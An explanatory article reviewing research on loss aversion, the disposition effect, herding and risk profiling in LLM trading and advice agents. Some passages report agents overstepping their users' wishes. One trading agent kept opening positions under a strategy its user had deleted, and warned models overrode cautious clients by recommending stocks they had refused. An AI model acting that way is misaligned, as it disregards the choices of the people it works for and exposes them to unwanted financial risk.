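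In a bandit with numerical payoffs, ordinary code would do posterior sampling more exactly and with less computation. A language model is more useful when the beliefs are hard to write as numbers. In the word game Wordle, for example, the agent's beliefs are about which hidden word fits the clues. GPT-4o with the procedure did slightly worse at Wordle than the best competing agent using the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good procedure can therefore sometimes make up for a weaker model.

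### Testing tools on selling decisions

No published study appears to compare loss aversion or selling decisions in the same agents with and without a calculator or code. The share in the earlier example would make a good test. Every agent would see the same price history and a current price of $50, but half would have paid $40 and half $60, and each could sell or keep the share. The same model would make this decision under several conditions.

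| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A forced immediate answer | The effect of the purchase price without written reasoning |
| Written reasoning | Whether reasoning alone reduces the effect |
| Reasoning and a program that only repeats the current price | Whether merely consulting a tool changes the choice |
| Reasoning and a calculator | Whether errors in arithmetic contribute |
| Reasoning, a calculator and a belief tracker | Whether mistaken forecasts contribute |
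| All of these, and a selling rule that the agent can override | Whether the agent overrides the rule more often when selling means taking a loss |

Agents should be able to override the rule, because a binding rule that ignores the purchase price would remove the disposition effect automatically. They should also face mixed gambles under the same conditions. If the calculator brought λ to 1 but the purchase price still affected selling, correcting the arithmetic in gambles would not be enough to correct selling decisions.

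Researchers would need to record whether the agent used each tool and how much reasoning it wrote before answering. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the reasoning-effort setting often had little effect on the length of the reasoning, so the setting alone is a poor measure of how much a model reasoned.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that without a calculator the agents sell 30% of winners and 10% of losers, and that with one they sell 25% and 15%. The calculator has then halved the gap from 20 points to 10. Detecting each gap separately is easier than detecting the difference between them, which requires

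n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.10² ≈ 480

independent decisions in each of the four groups, compared with about 60 per group to detect the original gap of 20 points.

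## What follows for delegating economic decisions

Many investors already ask language models for help. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% would use it when deciding where to invest. The case for also letting an agent place the trades has four premises: loss aversion and the disposition effect cost people money, these biases are weaker in agents than in people, they remain weaker when agents trade, and a less biased agent gets better results for its client.

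The biases cost some people money. Selling winners and keeping losers lowered returns for the investors Odean studied, though the same habit can be profitable where prices tend to revert. A loss-averse investor may also be willing to accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller losses.

Agents seem less biased with stated gambles, since most of the models tested in June 2026 had a λ close to 1. The evidence on selling decisions is poor because most experiments can't separate the effect of the purchase price from other reasons to sell. Models also have other investor biases. The economist T. Clifton Green reports in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) that models rank stocks largely by extrapolating past returns, even though they can describe the research on this mistake. He also reports that better prompts helped only modestly.

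### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of agents in use. It covers two fleets of agents that traded cryptocurrencies in 2026. Barton and colleagues built both systems and publish only aggregate data. Their main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, suits a group that builds such software. But they also report that neither fleet could predict prices, and they retract three of their own earlier findings.

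| | Vaults | Futures agents |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Number | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
| Money | Users' real cryptocurrency | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, at live prices |
| Market | 12 "memecoins" | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 transactions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 executed orders |

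The median vault ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of vaults made a profit. Fees could explain much of this. Every swap cost 2.3%, so swapping the whole balance 30 times would lose half of it even if prices didn't change. The vaults averaged about 86 transactions each, though not every transaction necessarily used the whole balance.

Perpetual futures are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. They let a trader take a position larger than the money backing it, and the ratio of the position to that money is the leverage. At a leverage of 5, a price move of nearly 20% against the trader uses up the backing, and the exchange liquidates (closes) the position.

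Users' settings largely determined how much leverage the futures agents took. Each step up a user's 1-to-5 risk slider added 0.425 to the leverage. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely. Stable differences between agents, which include these settings, explained 60% of the variation in leverage. Recent profits and losses had no comparable influence, so there is no sign of strong loss chasing, although Barton and colleagues don't report how positions changed after a loss.

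The agents did not adjust their leverage to market volatility either. Median leverage was 5.0 in both the least volatile sixth of positions and the most volatile sixth, where prices were 5.7 times as volatile. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the least volatile sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile. An agent could show no loss aversion in a laboratory gamble (λ = 1) and still take these positions, because a setting chosen in advance mostly determined the size of the bet.

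Barton and colleagues also had the agents work out, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45% of entries, but those positions were the same size as the others. As with the calculator and the losing share, a correct sum did not change the decision. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of those without one. Barton and colleagues think the agents stated the distance mainly when they were already trading aggressively, so stating it probably did not cause the extra liquidations, but it did not prevent them either.

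### Did the agents do worse than people?

Over four days in August, the futures agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades. Retail traders on the same exchange, with accounts of $1,000 to $100,000, made money on 50% of 16,009 trades. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours.

This gap is less certain than it looks because trades on the same day depend on the same market. Barton and colleagues warn that intervals based on individual trades are about 2.5 times too narrow. Treating the 353 trades as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the 41%, so the corrected margin is about 13 points, or a range from 28% to 54%. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of entries, compared with about 60% for the traders, so a few days of falling prices could have produced the gap.

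A win rate doesn't measure profit. A trader who always takes gains at 4% and cuts losses at 2% breaks even, before fees, by winning a third of the time. The agents' cumulative loss is stronger evidence that they traded badly. Between 8 June and 26 July they lost $217,000 at a constant fee rate, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulated ones ignored some trading costs.

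These results don't show that bias caused the losses. An agent can weigh gains and losses without bias and still lose money if it can't predict prices and pays a fee on every trade. A stronger model may not solve that problem. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, they found no detectable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Claude was much more consistent, changing its choice in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models, but its choices were no more profitable.

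### Gains that became losses

The data on closed positions come closest to the disposition effect. Barton and colleagues found that 43.2% of 6,400 closed positions were up by at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening. Of the positions that reached this gain, 49.3% closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept half of their best gain.

The agents appeared to hold their winners too long, the reverse of the disposition effect, but some of the price peaks behind this result may have come after the agents had sold. The peaks were measured over the 24 hours after an agent opened a position, and the typical agent had sold after about two hours. The examples below all start from a purchase at 100.

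| What happened | Counts among the gains that became losses? | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to 104 and falls to 98, and the agent sells | Yes | Keeping a winner and selling a loser |
| The price falls to 98, the agent sells, and the price later reaches 104 | Yes | Selling a loser quickly |
| The price falls to about 80 and the exchange liquidates the position | No | Keeping a loser |

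The record contains both liquidated positions and gains that became losses. The 205 liquidations were only 3.2% of positions but made up 74% of gross losses. An agent that holds a losing position until it is liquidated is behaving like an investor with a disposition effect, while an agent that sells at a small loss is doing the opposite. The fleet may include both kinds of agent, or the same agents may do both.

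Measuring the disposition effect would require the proportions of gains and losses realized (PGR and PLR), and Barton and colleagues report neither. Their data on holding times may suggest the reverse effect. Positions held for under an hour had a median return of −0.15%, and those held for more than a day had a median return of +0.23%, whereas a disposition effect would tend to produce gains in the quick sales and losses in the positions left open. But agents stated both a stop and a target in about 83% of entries, so many exits may have followed a plan made before any gain or loss occurred.

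Automatically closing each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved on the agents' own exits by 0.39 percentage points per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. However, none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have made a profit. The improvement also depends on the tendency of losing positions to get worse during those weeks, because no exit rule can change the average result before fees if prices move at random.

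### Pictures that change the choice but not the forecast

An experiment with irrelevant pictures gives clearer evidence that a model may forecast well and still choose badly. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. If p is the chance that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when p is above 0.8.

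Before each choice, Zheng had the models describe the memories that a picture brought to mind, and told them that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from gloomy to cheerful. Each step towards cheerful raised the chance of buying the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, which gives about 15 points. The models' stated probability that the stock was good rose by only 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct value.

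The models' mistake was the opposite of loss aversion. They bought the stock 46% of the time, far more often than their own stated probabilities justified. In the simple version of prospect theory, anyone with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 1.8 would refuse this stock even if certain it was good. When told to base the choice only on their stated probability, the models still bought the stock more often than those probabilities justified.

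The pictures had much less effect on newer models: about 2.4 points per step in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, but 0.3 in the GPT-5.4 family. Irrelevant training text also influenced decisions. Zheng fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o mini on cheerful restaurant reviews and another on gloomy ones. The copy trained on cheerful reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the other.

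### Whose attitude to losses?

Even an agent that has a λ of 1 in every situation may be wrong for its client. Suppose a client has $100,000 that she needs for a house in a year. A savings account pays 3%. A share fund is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 18%, an average gain of 6%. If she puts a fraction s of her money in the fund and the rest in savings, her return is (3 + 27s)% in a good year and (3 − 21s)% in a bad one.

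An agent with a λ of 1 looks only at the average, 3 + 3s, and puts everything in the fund. Now suppose that the client counts losses from her $100,000 and weighs them λ times as heavily as gains. Up to s = 1/7, even a bad year leaves her with no loss, so more of the fund is better. Beyond that point, her value is

½ × (3 + 27s) + ½ × λ × (3 − 21s)

which falls as s rises if λ is above 13.5/10.5, or about 1.29.

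| | λ = 1 | λ above 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the fund | 100% | 14% |
| After a good year | $130,000 | $106,857 |
| After a bad year | $82,000 | $100,000 |
| Average | $106,000 | $103,429 |

The protection costs her $2,571 on average. If $82,000 won't buy the house, that is a reasonable price, and an agent that "corrects" her loss aversion harms her. How much she should hold in the fund also depends on which estimate of human loss aversion fits her. With Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's λ of 1.31, she should hold 14% in the fund, and with Yechiam and Zeif's 1.07, she should hold all of it there.

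The same preference is harder to defend for money she won't touch for 20 years. If the yearly odds stay the same and she keeps the proportions fixed, the cautious portfolio grows to about $196,000 on average and the fund to about $321,000. The fund has a 25% chance of ending below $100,000, so caution isn't obviously a mistake. But she should see these figures before an agent acts on her dislike of a single bad year.

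Wanting protection from future losses is also different from refusing to sell a share because its price has fallen below what the investor paid. When deciding how much to put at risk, an agent can take into account her loss aversion (λ). When deciding what to sell, it can ignore purchase prices except for their tax consequences. This would give her the protection she wants without the disposition effect.

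Developers can fine-tune a model towards a client's attitude to risk, but they have to know that attitude first. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual question about it is unreliable. In a US survey, 41% of people gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks when asked again two years later. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 800 of these households and changed only that answer. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating the request with the same answer moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

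Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also led models to override cautious clients. Clients who had refused any risk were told to put 22% in stocks, up from 4% without the warning. Asking the client a follow-up question worked much better. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and when the client confirmed the new answer, the models still acted on it. These clients were scripted, though, and real ones will reply less clearly.

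A client may be willing to take risks without being able to afford a loss. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that for most GPT models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the power to predict the portfolio, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 used the client's details more evenly. The house buyer could therefore get a portfolio full of shares just by calling herself adventurous. If she says nothing about risk, the level she gets may depend on which model she uses. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that, without an assigned profile, Llama gave fairly conservative answers, Gemini moderate ones and GPT moderately aggressive ones.

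### Many agents making the same trade

A trade that suits one client can cause trouble if thousands of agents make it together. One worry is that agents will follow the crowd, as people do in bubbles. To test this, Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

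The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The price adjusts after each trade. In one version everyone knows there is news about the asset, and in the other the price-setter is unsure, so the price moves too little.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| News certain: followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
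| News certain: traded the same way whatever the signal | 19% | 9.4% |
| News uncertain: followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| News uncertain: traded the same way whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Agents herded less than people. Even the 9.4% consisted entirely of trades against the crowd, and Hansen and Lee trace these to a mistake. In one session, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent considering a bad signal valued the asset at 30, because a bad signal on its own leaves a 30% chance of 100, and decided to buy. It should have combined the signal with the 15.52% chance implied by the earlier trades:

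0.3 × 0.1552 / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) = 7.3%

The asset was therefore worth about 7.30, and the agent should have sold.

Following one's own signal, which Hansen and Lee call rational, isn't always the most profitable choice. When the news was uncertain, following the crowd was the better choice in 37% of the agents' decisions, but they never did it. When the prompt stated that following the crowd was optimal, they did so in 47% of all decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The agents' choices could also depend on color. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

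Agents don't have to copy one another to act alike. Copies of one model that read the same news may reach the same conclusion separately. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, which raises the figure to 2.2.

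More capable models may make this worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models and found that more capable ones made more similar trades, even after allowing for their shared response to mispricing. Whether two models came from the same developer made no clear difference. In simulated markets with accurate information, more agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

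Something similar may have happened among the live vaults. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. They all ran the same model in the same software, so they may have acted alike without copying one another. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

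Removing the disposition effect could make agents' trades more alike. Investors who react to their purchase prices sell at different times because they bought at different prices. Agents that ignore purchase prices and share a forecast will all try to sell at once.

### Advice instead of delegation

A client can also keep the final decision and use a model as an adviser. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt and colleagues, 2025) is a trial of this arrangement, registered in September 2025. The researchers planned to recruit 294 people from an online investor community for a version of Weber and Camerer's task in which each asset rises by 6% or falls by 5% every round. One group would trade alone, another could ask ChatGPT anything, and a third would have ChatGPT with prewritten prompts that explained the game to it and updated it after each round.

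The main outcome is PGR minus PLR. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.137 between two groups. But in the earlier data the researchers used to plan the trial, the average disposition effect was slightly below zero. If the trial's participants are similar, ChatGPT will have no average bias to remove, though it could still help people sell losing assets that are likely to keep falling. An asset in this game is worth holding only if its chance of rising is above 5/11, or about 45%. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, and no results appear to have been published.

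### What to test before delegating

A buyer learns little about an agent from a trial period with real money. Suppose the agent beats the alternative by an average of 0.05% a day, a very large advantage, and the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of 1%. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage requires (2.8 × 1 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 trading days, or about 12 years. A buyer can find problems much sooner by testing the agent's choices, changing one detail and seeing whether the decision changes.

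| Change | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| The price the client paid for a share | Makes the same decision, apart from tax |
| The client's answer about risk | Asks whether the change is deliberate |
| An unrelated picture or story in the conversation | Makes the same decision |
| The volatility of the asset | Takes a smaller position when volatility is higher |
| A written instruction that conflicts with a setting | Follows whichever the seller says has priority |
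| An instruction that the client deletes | Stops following it |
| A stop order that fails | Closes the position or alerts the client |

The last three come from faults in the live fleets. In the vaults, settings overrode written instructions, but among the futures agents, written instructions often overrode the trading-frequency setting. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

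The buyer should also run two identical copies side by side to see how much results vary by chance. In one of Barton and colleagues' comparisons, two agents were identical except that their schedules were 15 minutes apart, and one gained $21 while the other lost $88. Running many copies with different clients' details would show how often they all make the same trade.

Software that the agent can't change should enforce limits on stakes and leverage, since models playing the slot machine went bankrupt far more often when they chose their own bets. For the house buyer, the software could block any portfolio that might leave her with less than $100,000 after a bad year. An agent that keeps to this limit will earn less on average than one with a λ of 1, so judging it by its returns alone would penalise it for doing what she asked.
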